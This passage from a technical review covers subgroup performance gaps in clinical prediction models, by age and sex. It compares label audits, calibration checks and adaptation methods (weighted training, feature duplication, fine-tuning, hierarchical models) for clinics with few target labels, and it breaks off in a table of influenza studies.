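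A team can also hold age constant when it compares women with men. Petersen and colleagues point out that if a model works badly in older people and the women in the data are older than the men, an age gap will look like a sex gap. Such overlaps are probably common. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for subgroups in which several clinical risk models performed differently. Age and female sex appeared consistently, but most of the subgroups it found involved three or more variables.

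Weighted evaluation can miss a poor model. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.50 in both the subgroup and the weighted population, so the difference is about zero. The difference is also about zero if the model performs badly at every age on inputs typical of older patients. A zero difference therefore shows that the model performs similarly on similar patients, though it may perform badly on all of them.

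### Tests on census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tried weighted evaluation on simulated data. They trained each model on 50,000 people and tested it on 20,000. As the theory predicts, matching the inputs explained the performance differences only when the groups differed by covariate shift or when the inputs almost completely revealed the group.

The real data came from a US census survey of California, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict whether working adults earned more than $50,000, using about 950,000 records. The other was to predict whether low-income people aged 65 or under had public health insurance, using about 730,000 records.

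Knowing a person's group improved insurance predictions in nearly all groups, and matching the inputs generally didn't explain the performance differences. For income, knowing the group helped less, and the inputs explained more of the differences. The insurance result suggests that the same answers mean different things in different groups, while the income result looks more like a difference in how common each answer is across groups.

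Calibration errors were small in both tasks, but in the income task the same score corresponded to a different outcome rate for the smallest group, which had 8,910 people. Adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group may have been too small to influence the shared model properly. These comparisons show how to use the method, but they can't show which cause is most common in health data, because none of them concerns age, sex or a diagnosis and nobody knows the true causes of the differences.

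### Whether an unavoidable gap is unfair

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) uses coins to argue that a fair algorithm can have unequal error rates between groups. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads and goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the probability is above one half. In the first room, 12 coins are labelled 0.75 and 8 are labelled 0.125. In the second, 10 are labelled 0.6 and 10 are labelled 0.4. Half the coins in each room land heads, but the algorithm misses 10% of the heads in the first room and 40% in the second. The AUC is 0.80 in the first room and 0.60 in the second.

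In Hedden's example, nobody is treated unfairly for being in the second room. He concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, and that of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups might be necessary.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, accepts the coin example but denies that it applies to most machine learning. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a model predicts a patient's outcome from data about other people. The coin example therefore doesn't settle whether equal error rates are necessary for such models.

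The more important difference for a health classifier is that a predicted risk of 0.6 reflects only what the clinic has measured, whereas a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the next toss. If a new blood test could divide the older patients in the opening example into people with a risk of 0.1 and people with a risk of 0.9, their AUC would rise to 0.90. A model using the test could then avoid a gap that was unavoidable with the old inputs.

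*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) argues that a model is unjust if developers could improve its performance for a systematically disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss for advantaged groups. The injustice is less serious if the gap has an innocent statistical cause, and worse if the cause is less innocent, such as medical research that treated men as the normal patients. On this view, a team can't excuse a gap merely by showing that its model makes the best use of the available inputs, because someone chose which inputs to collect.

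Some inputs are clearly worse for one group. Petersen and colleagues describe chest X-ray models that detected certain conditions, including a collapsed lung, less well in women than in men, even when the training data contained only women. This may be because breast tissue partly obscures the lungs. They also suggest that other illnesses complicate predictions in older people, and that unmeasured changes in hormone levels complicate some predictions in women.

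The benefit of better inputs has to be measured. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk by Cardiac Biomarkers*, Welsh, Hart and colleagues (2016) reported a C-index, a version of AUC for events over time, of 0.657 in British men aged 60 to 79 and 0.752 in a younger group of men and women. Adding a blood marker of strain on the heart raised the C-index by 0.017 in the older men and did not detectably improve it in the younger group, so the marker closed less than a fifth of the gap. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differed in sex, location and the definition of an event. In the intensive-care study, adding early radiology reports and heart-tracing measurements did not measurably improve performance overall.

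A team could also close a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group. In the opening example, they could add noise to the younger patients' scores until their AUC fell to 0.60, which would help no older patient. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down* and note that it can cause harm, such as missed cancers. An unavoidable gap may still justify extra tests or closer follow-up for the group whose predictions are less reliable.

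### Checking the labels

A team with a gap too large for chance should start with the labels, because most of the later checks depend on them.

Random label errors in one group lower its measured AUC even if the model works equally well in both groups. Suppose the true AUC is 0.90 in both groups and half the patients in each have the outcome. If a random 10% of one group's labels are wrong, its measured AUC falls to 0.82. A group with accurate labels would still have a measured AUC of 0.90, so the label errors would account for the entire gap of 0.08.

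A model can also learn the wrong pattern from systematic errors in its training labels. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) describes how records often count untested patients as non-cases, so a group that doctors test less has more hidden cases. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses. It underestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group when diabetes was defined by blood test results as well as diagnoses, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race and ethnicity as inputs didn't prevent this.

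Using age and sex as inputs may even increase the damage from mislabelling. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's cases as non-cases in the training images, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the group was hard to identify from the image, because the models could learn the right pattern from everyone else. The easier the group was to identify, the more accuracy fell for that group. A model given age and sex can identify those groups perfectly.

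The most direct check is to have clinicians re-examine a random sample of records from each group. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic labels with a radiologist's reading for 1,200 reports that the software had marked as showing no abnormality. According to Petersen and colleagues, the labels were least accurate for the oldest patients. A clinic should sample both cases and non-cases, because either alone can reveal only one kind of error.

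### Checking the spread of risk

The next step is to calculate the AUC that the group's predicted risks would produce if they were correct. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulate an outcome for each patient, using the predicted risk as its probability. They repeat this at least 100 times and calculate AUC from the simulated outcomes. They compare whole populations, but the calculation is the same for subgroups. In the opening example, it gives AUCs of 0.90 and 0.60, which match the observed values.

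In one simulation, patients in the new population were more alike, and AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The expected AUC was also about 0.88, so the model was not at fault. In another, the predictors were weaker but the patients were more varied, so AUC stayed at 0.92. The expected AUC was 0.96, so the model was at fault even though its AUC had not fallen.

An observed AUC well below the expected one means that the predictions are wrong, but the ranking can't always be improved. If the model gave the older patients in the opening example risks of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, the expected AUC would be 0.90 and the observed one 0.60, although the ranking was already the best possible. Even when the two AUCs agree, the model may be ignoring a useful input.

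Calculating the expected AUC requires no labels, which is convenient in a small group. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a version of this calculation that first uses the available labels to correct the overall level and spread of the predicted risks.

### Checking calibration in each group

Comparing calibration across groups shows whether the same score means the same risk in each. The team should compare predicted and observed outcome rates separately for low-risk and high-risk patients within each group, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group's average. A difference in calibration between groups suggests that group membership carries information the model isn't using, or that the labels are biased.

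Good calibration does not rule out a fault in the model. In the opening example, a model that gave every older patient a risk of 50% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but its AUC there would fall to 0.50.

Calibration to the training data can also preserve a fault. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained models to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, so the models learned to use the drain as a sign of the condition. One model's AUC was 0.23 when the cases had no drain and the non-cases had one. Recalibrating patients with and without drains separately, as if the condition were equally common in both groups, raised the AUC to 0.73. The model had learned useful signs of disease, but the drain had affected its predictions more.

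Recalibrating by age band normally leaves AUC within each band unchanged, but it can correct the predicted risks and the comparisons between bands.

### Checking errors at the working threshold

The practical harm of a gap depends on the threshold at which the clinic acts. These are the error rates in the opening example.

| Threshold | Younger cases flagged | Younger non-cases flagged | Older cases flagged | Older non-cases flagged |
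|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the clinic flags every older patient and so misses no cases among them, while at 0.7 it misses all of those cases. If the follow-up test is cheap and harmless, the lower threshold may be acceptable. If the follow-up is an operation, the clinic probably needs another test for older patients before it acts on the score.

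### Training a model for the group alone

The last check is to train a model only on the group in question and test it on other patients from the same group. If it clearly outperforms the shared model on those patients, the shared model is at fault, perhaps because the inputs relate to the outcome differently in this group. Making the shared model more flexible or adding separate terms for the group may then help.

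If the group's own model does no better, the task may be hard or the group may have too few labels. Petersen and colleagues recommend tracking performance as the number of training patients grows. More labels would probably help if performance is still rising, but if it has levelled off, the group probably needs better inputs.

Training data from other groups can also help a group more than data from its own patients. In Petersen and colleagues' earlier work on detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved performance in both sexes. A model trained only on a few dozen older patients will therefore often perform worse than the shared model, even when those patients' labels could help correct a fault in the shared model.

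## Adapting a model with few target labels

A few dozen target labels are usually too few to train a good model from scratch, but they can help correct a model that already works on other patients. The table lists six options, starting with the one that relies most on the source.

| Method | Patients used in training | What the target labels can change |
|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | Source | Nothing |
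| Pooled training | Source and target, all counting equally | Very little, if source patients far outnumber target patients |
| Weighted training | Source and target, with a chosen balance | More, as the target's weight increases |
| Feature duplication | Source and target | The effect of each feature in the target |
| Fine-tuning | Target, starting from the source model | Some or all of the model's parameters |
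| Target-only model | Target | Everything |

None of these methods uses age or sex to decide what to carry over from the source.

### Pooled and weighted training

A team that leaves the source model unchanged can use all its target labels for testing. Pooled training fits one model to the source and target patients together. With 10,000 source patients and 200 target patients, the target supplies only about 2% of the data. If fever is a sign of infection in the source but not in the target, the pooled model will mostly learn the source pattern.

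Weighted training lets the team choose the balance. Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, minimise

(1 − α) × (average loss over the *m* source patients) + α × (average loss over the *n* target patients).

A patient's loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that patient's actual outcome. Setting α to 0 gives the source model, and setting it to 1 gives the target-only model. Pooled training corresponds to α = *n* ÷ (*m* + *n*), which is 0.02 in the example. At α = 0.5, each target patient counts as much as 50 source patients, so a wrong target label also has 50 times the weight of a wrong source label.

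To show how α should depend on the number of labels, Wang and colleagues use an upper limit on the model's error in the target population:

error ≤ lowest achievable error + 4√[C × (α² ÷ *n* + (1 − α)² ÷ *m*)] + 2(1 − α)*d*.

Here *d* measures how much the populations differ, and C is larger for more flexible models. The square-root term is the error from having a limited number of patients, and the last term is the error from learning from patients who differ from the target population.

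If the populations are identical, *d* is zero and pooled training gives the lowest limit. If *n* is greater than 4C ÷ *d*², the lowest limit is at α = 1, which means ignoring the source. Otherwise, the best α is between the pooled value and 1. The table gives the α that minimises the limit for 10,000 source patients and two invented values of 4C ÷ *d*².

| Target labels | Pooled training | Similar populations (4C ÷ *d*² = 100,000) | Different populations (4C ÷ *d*² = 1,000) |
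|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.088 |
| 2,000 | 0.167 | 0.215 | 1 |

So α should rise as the team collects more target labels, and start lower if there are more source labels. The formula describes a worst case, and *d* and C are hard to estimate for real patients, so Wang and colleagues choose α by cross-validation. With 20 labels, perhaps two of them cases, cross-validation will mostly pick up noise. A team with so few labels would probably do better to fix α in advance, at no more than a few times the pooled value.

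### Feature duplication

A single set of coefficients can't represent a symptom that means different things in two populations. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, solves this by making three copies of every feature: a general copy, a source copy and a target copy. If **x** is a patient's list of features and **0** is an equally long list of zeros, the new lists are

source patient: ⟨**x**, **x**, **0**⟩

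target patient: ⟨**x**, **0**, **x**⟩.

The team then trains an ordinary model on all the patients together. Suppose the features are fever and cough, and a patient has a fever but no cough. The patient's feature list is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) in the source population and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) in the target population. The effect of fever in the target is its general coefficient plus its target coefficient. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) describes the method as one shared set of parameters plus a separate set for each population.

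The usual penalty on squared coefficients discourages different feature effects in the two populations without good evidence. The smallest possible penalty is 0.67 if fever has a total effect of 1 in both populations, but 2 if its effect is 1 in the source and −1 in the target. With no target labels, a linear model would give each feature half its source effect in the target, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

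Daumé tested the method on 20 language tasks, such as finding names in text. The method came first or tied for first in 12 of them and did worse than pooled training in the other eight. These are the error rates for one task from each group.

| Method | Biomedical abstracts | One section of a general text collection |
|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 12.02% | 3.57% |
| Pooled training | 5.43% | 3.14% |
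| Weighted training | 4.15% | 3.11% |
| Feature duplication | 3.61% | 4.89% |
| Target-only model | 4.15% | 6.59% |

The source model beat the target-only model in all eight tasks where duplication did worse than pooling. Daumé suggests that the source and target were so similar in these tasks that the extra features didn't help. A team with enough labels to test both models can check for this by comparing them before trying duplication.

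When a clinic has very few labels, the source model often performs best. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024) advises caution with feature duplication when biological datasets are small.

### Fine-tuning and target-only training

Fine-tuning continues training the source model on target patients. The team needs the source model but not the source data, which helps when a hospital can't share its patients' records. Wang and colleagues argue that having the source data as well is at least as good in principle, because a trained model keeps only part of the information in its training data.

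With few target labels, the main danger is that the model loses useful patterns from the source data and fits the peculiarities of a handful of patients. Daumé describes an earlier method that limits both problems by penalising the squared distance between the new coefficients and the source coefficients. A very large penalty leaves the source model unchanged, while a penalty of zero gives a model trained only on the target data.

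In a neural network, the team can also limit how many parameters change. *AutoAdapt* (2026), which adapts clinical models with few labels, compares training only a new final layer with updating the last two blocks of the network (about 6.3 million parameters) and with full fine-tuning (about 26.8 million). Twenty patients can't determine millions of parameters, so the result depends heavily on the starting point and on when training stops.

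Fine-tuning may also be unnecessary. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) tested fine-tuning on crop measurements. In one wheat task, with 24 target labels for training and 24 for choosing settings, pooling several source datasets gave a lower error than fine-tuning.

The target-only model carries over no faults from the source, but it has nothing to fall back on if a subgroup has no cases.

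### Weighted training on brain scans

Wang and colleagues tested weighted training on 15,363 people from 20 brain-imaging studies. Tasks included distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people (2,095 people in total), doing the same for schizophrenia (1,019), and predicting the age of 11,601 healthy people from their scans. The inputs also included demographic and clinical facts, genetic factors and cognitive scores. For Alzheimer's disease, they included a short cognitive test that doctors often use in diagnosis, which may partly explain the high AUCs.

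The researchers treated one sex, age band or study as the source and another as the target. For Alzheimer's disease, neural networks did worse when trained without target data than when trained on the target group itself.

| Source and target | Trained on the source group | Trained on the target group |
|---|---|---|
| Men to women | 0.928 | 0.942 |
| Over 80 to under 65 | 0.825 | 0.935 |

The type of model mattered more than adaptation in the second of these moves. An *ensemble*, which combines many models' predictions, reached an AUC of 0.924 on people under 65 after training only on people over 80. Adding 10% of the target labels raised this to 0.957. In the move from men to women, the ensemble reached 0.957 without any target labels.

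In the Alzheimer's data, 10% of the labels meant 31 to 49 people for each age band, 94 for men and 116 for women. About half the people in the whole dataset had the disease, so a clinic where 10% of patients have the outcome would need about five times as many randomly chosen labels to get as many cases.

These are the ensemble's AUCs for transfer from one sex to the other. The last column shows AUCs for models trained on 80% of the target group and no source data.

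| Task | Source and target | No target labels | 10% of target labels | Target group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Men to women | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Women to men | 0.943 | 0.937 | 0.949 |
| Schizophrenia | Men to women | 0.760 | 0.790 | 0.740 |
| Schizophrenia | Women to men | 0.736 | 0.808 | 0.811 |

AUC fell in one of the four moves. In a figure caption, Wang and colleagues write that it fell for women, but their detailed results show that it rose slightly for women and fell slightly for men.

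Weighted training also raised AUC in 24 of the 32 moves between age bands. But for Alzheimer's disease in people over 80, it lowered AUC for models from three of the four source bands, including a drop from 0.944 to 0.939 for the model trained on people aged 65 to 70. A model trained on most of the over-80s' own data reached only 0.908, so their labels may have been less informative than those of younger people.

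The other falls mostly fit this explanation. The table counts all 36 moves between sexes and age bands by whether the source model was initially better or worse than a model trained on 80% of the target group.

| Source model's AUC at the start | AUC rose with 10% of target labels | AUC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Below that of the target-trained model | 23 | 2 |
| Above that of the target-trained model | 4 | 7 |

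This resembles Daumé's finding that adaptation can worsen performance when the source model is already better than the target-only model. Chance may explain part of the pattern, since an unusually high AUC is more likely to fall than to rise. The falls were also small, at most 0.007, whereas the largest gain was 0.117.

The choice of α may have caused some of the falls. Wang and colleagues tried only values from 0.5 to about 0.91, although their own guidelines recommend a much smaller α when target labels are scarce. For the move from men to women, pooled training corresponds to an α of 0.11. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search for α may have been inadequate in one of the brain-age analyses.

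They also don't report results for a pooled model or for a target-only model trained on the same 10% of labels. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the weighting and how much from having the labels.

The study also tested eight established adaptation methods, and none significantly beat plain training on the source data. These methods usually don't use target labels, so this result is better evidence for collecting target labels than for weighted training in particular.

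Moving a model from one study to another is more like moving it to a new clinic. With 14 to 53 target labels, weighted training raised AUC in all 32 such moves. When the target was the schizophrenia study in Utrecht, about 20 labels raised AUC from 0.67–0.74 to about 0.95 or more. A gain that large is suspicious. The models' inputs showed which values were missing, so the models may have learned a difference in how researchers recorded data on patients and healthy volunteers. In the other 16 schizophrenia moves, the median AUC gain was 0.02.

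Wang and colleagues don't report AUC by age and sex after the moves between studies. They do report smaller equalized-odds gaps after weighted training.

### When adaptation widens a gap

*Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias* (Salmani and Lewis, 2024) compared two versions of the same neural network for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. One had been pretrained on everyday photographs, and the researchers trained only its last layers on the scans. They trained the other on the scans alone. They also trained a smaller network from scratch.

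| Model | Accuracy | Gap between the sexes | Largest gap between age bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on photographs | 92.30% | 0.95 points | 5.25 points |
| Same network, trained from scratch | 91.73% | 0.34 points | 0.99 points |
| Smaller network, trained from scratch | 91.81% | 0.40 points | 1.35 points |

The three models had almost the same overall accuracy, so a team that looked only at that measure would have missed the age gap. But the study included only 200 people, and its significance test compared repeated training runs on those same people, so the test shows that the difference was consistent across runs, not that it would appear in other patients. The network was also pre-trained on photographs rather than on data from another patient population. It may have done worse for some ages because most of its layers could not adjust to brain scans, in which case training more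 layers might have narrowed the gap.

Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, found that fine-tuning a heart-rate model could greatly reduce its average error while widening the gap between men and women. They also tried to narrow such gaps by giving more weight during training to the sex with the larger error. When they moved a model from intensive-care monitors to smartphone recordings, this weighting reduced the gap from 4.9 to 2.0 beats per minute, but the model became less accurate for both sexes. The average error rose from 21.1 to 37.9 beats per minute for women, and by even more for men.

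Fine-tuning can also target under-represented groups. Wang, Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction*, first trained models for heart disease and dementia on the majority groups, then fine-tuned a copy on each under-represented subgroup. They report that this did better than other fairness methods in all subgroups, including very small ones. This is promising for groups such as men over 80, though a subgroup with no cases would still be a problem.

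Adaptation without labels can also help some ages and harm others. For *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 Canadians talking about their habits. They trained models to detect moments of ambivalence, then adapted them to each of 75 test participants using that person's unlabelled video. They measured performance with an average F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the right moments and raises few false alarms.

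All four adaptation methods improved the overall average, from 0.489 for the unadapted model to between 0.492 and 0.542. Fine-tuning on each person's labelled video gave the best average, 0.586. Two of the four methods could do worse than the unadapted model for participants aged 45 to 54. That result could easily be chance, because only about 13 test participants were 45 or older if the test group had the same age mix as the whole dataset. Scores were generally higher for women than for men.

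Labels also help researchers choose between adapted models. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) tested label-free adaptation on Alzheimer's scans. The best adapted model reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the source model and 90.9% for a model trained on labelled target data. But the researchers needed target labels to identify it.

### What to do with 20, 200 or 2,000 labels

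The right way to adapt a model depends on the number of cases as well as the number of labels. If 10% of patients have the outcome, 20 labels will include about two cases, 200 about 20, and 2,000 about 200.

**With 20 labels**, the best evidence for adapting comes from the brain-imaging study, where weighted training helped in every move between studies with 14 to 53 labels. Those samples had many more cases than a typical clinic would get from the same number of labels. The wheat result supports relying on the source. The rest of this advice is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Two cases among the 20 labels are too few to choose between methods or test any subgroup, so by default the team should keep the source model unchanged and use the labels to look for an obvious failure. Pooled training is unlikely to help or harm much. If the team uses weighted training, it should keep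 α small. There is too little data for feature duplication to learn how the target differs, fine-tuning should change very few parameters, and a target-only model will probably be poor.

**With 200 labels**, the evidence favours keeping the source data. In the Alzheimer's study, models trained on about 250 to 390 people from a single age band did worse than the best source model in three of the five bands, even though about half the people in the dataset had the disease. Weighted training with about 100 labels slightly raised AUC for women and slightly lowered it for men. Choosing α by cross-validation is reasonable at this size, with pooled training among the options. Daumé's results support trying feature duplication if the target-only model beats the source model, although they come from language tasks with far more target data. Fine-tuning the last layers is a reasonable alternative when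 the source data are unavailable. Testing remains difficult because setting aside half the labels gives a test set with only about 10 cases, and the standard error at an AUC of 0.80 will be about 0.09 before any division by age or sex.

**With 2,000 labels**, the target-only model becomes competitive with models that use source data. The nearest evidence is from the brain-age task. Models trained on about 3,200 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, had an average error of 3.8 years. Weighted models trained on about 400 of those people plus data from another study had errors of 4.3 to 4.7 years. This shows that more target labels help, but not whether adding source data to the larger sample would have helped too. In theory, weighted training and feature duplication should now have enough data to learn real differences between the populations, and fine-tuning can safely change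 more of the model. Pooled training and the unchanged source model make sense mainly if the populations are very similar. But if men over 80 make up 5% of the target patients, the 2,000 labels will include only about 10 cases among them. Source data may therefore still improve predictions for these men, even if the target-only model is better overall.

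## Using age and sex in the adapted model

Fever may be a stronger sign of influenza in a 30-year-old than in an 80-year-old. Pooled training, feature duplication and fine-tuning can all adapt a model to the target population, but on their own they fit a single pattern to everyone in it. A team that knows each patient's age and sex can add them to the model's inputs, fit a separate model for each subgroup, or share parameters between subgroups through a hierarchy. It can instead try to remove information about age and sex from the model.

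### Age and sex as inputs

Suppose a logistic regression adds 2 points to a patient's score for fever and 1 point for cough. Adding an input for being 65 or over changes every older patient's score by the same amount, so an older patient with only a fever still scores higher than one with only a cough. If fever should add only 0.5 points for older patients, the model needs an *interaction*, a term that applies only to older patients with a fever and here subtracts 1.5 points.

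Letting each symptom's effect vary with age and with sex takes 20 interaction terms in a model with four symptoms, five age bands and two sexes. Neural networks and decision trees can learn interactions without having them specified, but only with enough patients in each subgroup.

The influenza evidence on adding age and sex is contradictory. In *Population-aware Hierarchical Bayesian Domain Adaptation* (2018), Mhasawade, Rehman and Chunara added them to duplicated features in four influenza studies, using 20% of the target's labels for training. AUC rose in all four, by 0.014 to 0.098. When the same team repeated the comparison in 2020, with the same numbers of observations and positive tests, AUC fell in all four, by 0.069 to 0.088. The 2020 paper does not explain the reversal. How the team coded the inputs or chose patients for the 20% may have affected AUC more than age and sex did.

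### Separate models

A separate model for each subgroup can learn any pattern, but it can't use data from patients outside that subgroup. GoViral, the study of volunteers at home, has 520 observations. If a fifth of them (104) are labeled, each of the ten subgroup models has about ten labels from which to estimate four symptom effects and a baseline. Across the four influenza studies, six of the 40 subgroups lacked either cases or non-cases, which made it impossible to train a separate model for them.

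Even with thousands of patients, training a separate model for each group can bring only small gains. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared model with group-specific ones on three collections of skin and eye photographs, using two types of neural network. Separate models changed the F1 score by −0.015 to +0.010.

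Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. Their models did best for each sex when trained on that sex alone. But every training set had the same total size, so the men-only set contained twice as many men as the balanced one. A clinic that splits its existing data by sex gains no extra men. The result supports collecting more patients from a subgroup, but it provides little evidence on whether to separate the patients a team already has.

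### The causal diagram behind the hierarchy

In a hierarchical model, each subgroup has its own parameters, but the fitting pulls them towards parameters shared with other subgroups. Mhasawade and colleagues designed their 2020 method to predict influenza from fever, cough, muscle pain and sore throat. One of the four studies serves as the target and the other three as sources. The method starts from a causal diagram with these arrows.

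| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Infection → symptoms | The virus causes the symptoms |
| Age and sex → infection | Some groups catch influenza more often |
| Age and sex → symptoms | The illness looks different in different groups |
| Collection mode → symptoms | People report symptoms differently at home and to a health worker |
| Age and sex → who is in the study | Some groups are over-represented |

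No arrow runs from the study or its collection mode to infection. The diagram therefore assumes that P(Y | D), the chance of infection Y given age and sex D, is the same in every study. The link between infection and symptoms X can differ, so the team needs target labels to learn it. With an asterisk for quantities specific to the target, Bayes' rule gives

P*(Y | X, D) = P*(X | Y, D) × P(Y | D) ÷ P*(X | D).

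Only P(Y | D) carries over from the sources unchanged, and it can't improve subgroup AUC because it is the same for everyone in a subgroup. Any improvement in ranking has to come from using source data on how symptoms relate to Y, and under the same causal diagram that relationship can differ between studies. Using these data may still help, since a slightly wrong estimate from the sources can be more accurate than a local one based on ten people, but the causal argument doesn't guarantee it.

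### The levels and the objective

Each set of parameters in the hierarchy contains one number per symptom.

| Level | Sets of parameters | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1 | None |
| Age and sex | 7 (five age bands, two sexes) | Whole population |
| Collection mode | 2 (self-reported, health worker) | All seven age and sex sets |
| Dataset | 4 | Its collection mode |

That makes 14 sets and 56 parameters. Men over 65 have no set of their own, so the method combines the set for people over 65 with the set for men.

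The method fits all the levels together by minimising

F = −Σ over datasets [Σ over symptoms (f + λ)θ − log Σ over symptoms exp(θ)] + β × Σ over sets (distance from parents).

Here θ is a symptom's parameter in one dataset, and f is the share of people with that symptom who tested positive. The first part favours large parameters for symptoms with a high f. The second part adds a penalty whenever a set of parameters differs from its parents, and a larger β increases that penalty. Mhasawade and colleagues set β to 0.2 after tuning and λ to 1. They estimate the single best value of each parameter because calculating the full range of plausible values would take too long.

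The formula is odd in two ways. Since f is a proportion, a study with 104 labels counts as much as one with 4,954, whereas in most hierarchical models the larger study's estimates would be pulled less. The formula also adds 1, a standard way to smooth counts, but here it turns proportions of 0.6 and 0.3 into 1.6 and 1.3, which removes most of the relative difference between two symptoms.

The formula also includes no patient data specific to the age and sex sets. Differences between age bands must come from the *priors*, initial estimates based on how well each symptom predicts infection in each age band and sex. The printed formula leaves these priors out. Without them, F has no minimum, because adding the same amount to every parameter at every level always lowers it. Anyone reusing the method should check the published code.

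### One subgroup's score

A second step combines the levels into a score for each patient:

score = γ₀ + γ₁ × (dataset sum) + γ₂ × (age sum) + γ₃ × (sex sum).

Each sum adds the parameters for the patient's symptoms. The collection mode and the whole population affect the score only through their influence on the other levels. The weights γ come from a least-squares fit to labelled patients, and none can be negative. So if the pattern for an age band is misleading in the target, the fit can remove it by setting γ₂ to zero, but can't reverse it.

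These invented parameters are for women aged 65 and over.

| Level | Weight | Fever | Cough | Muscle pain | Sore throat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Women | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let γ₀ be 0.05. A woman with fever and a sore throat scores

0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.51.

A woman with a cough and a sore throat scores

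0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.69.

The dataset's parameters alone would have ranked the woman with fever first, 0.6 to 0.4. The age level reverses the order because cough counts for more among older people in the other studies. The scores are not probabilities and can exceed 1, as with a woman who has all four symptoms and would score 1.34. Many women will have the same score because four yes-or-no symptoms allow only 16 combinations.

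If a subgroup's only labels are non-cases, the best least-squares fit sets every weight to zero and gives everybody the same score. The hierarchy can still supply symptom parameters for a one-class subgroup like this, but its weights have to be learned from other patients.

### When the method prefers local parameters

Mhasawade and colleagues also give a rule for when a subgroup should rely on its own dataset's parameters and when on the shared ones for its age and sex. For each symptom, take the subgroup's cases and find the difference between the share who have the symptom and the share who don't, ignoring the sign. If 90% of cases have a cough, the difference is 0.8, and if half do, it is zero. The average over the four symptoms is δ. The rule prefers local parameters in two situations:

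- δ is smaller in the dataset than in the same subgroup pooled across all the studies.
- Nearly everyone in the subgroup is a case in the dataset, and hardly anyone is in the pooled data.

Otherwise the rule selects the shared parameters. Suppose that, among older women with influenza in the target, 60% have fever, 70% cough, 50% muscle pain and 40% a sore throat. The differences between the proportions with and without each symptom are 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.2, so δ is 0.2. If δ is 0.5 in the pooled data, the rule selects the local parameters. The argument is that symptoms are less common among the target's cases, and a rarer event carries more information when it occurs.

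This is a poor test of which parameters predict better, because δ leaves out non-cases. If 90% of cases and 90% of non-cases have a cough, the cough doesn't help tell them apart, yet it contributes 0.8 to δ. The proof also fails for symptoms that are rare among cases. If 10% of the dataset's cases and 60% of the pooled cases have a symptom, the differences are 0.8 and 0.2, and the proof wrongly implies that the symptom is more common in the dataset.

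A useful side effect of the rule is that the first condition can't favour local parameters when there is only one case, because every symptom is then either present or absent and δ takes its maximum value of 1. The second condition is harder to defend because it can apply only if infection risk given age and sex differs between studies, which the causal diagram rules out.

In the published results, 10 of the 34 subgroups with both cases and non-cases used local parameters. Six of those were in FluWatch, an English household study. Mhasawade and colleagues report that the fitted parameters follow the rule, but they don't explain how the rule relates to the weights.

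### Is infection risk the same in every study?

The share of positive tests varied widely between the four studies.

| Study | Positive tests | Who gave a sample |
|---|---|---|
| GoViral | 291 of 520 (56%) | Volunteers who felt ill |
| FluWatch | 567 of 915 (62%) | Members of English households who fell ill |
| Hong Kong | 1,471 of 4,954 (30%) | People living with a confirmed influenza patient |
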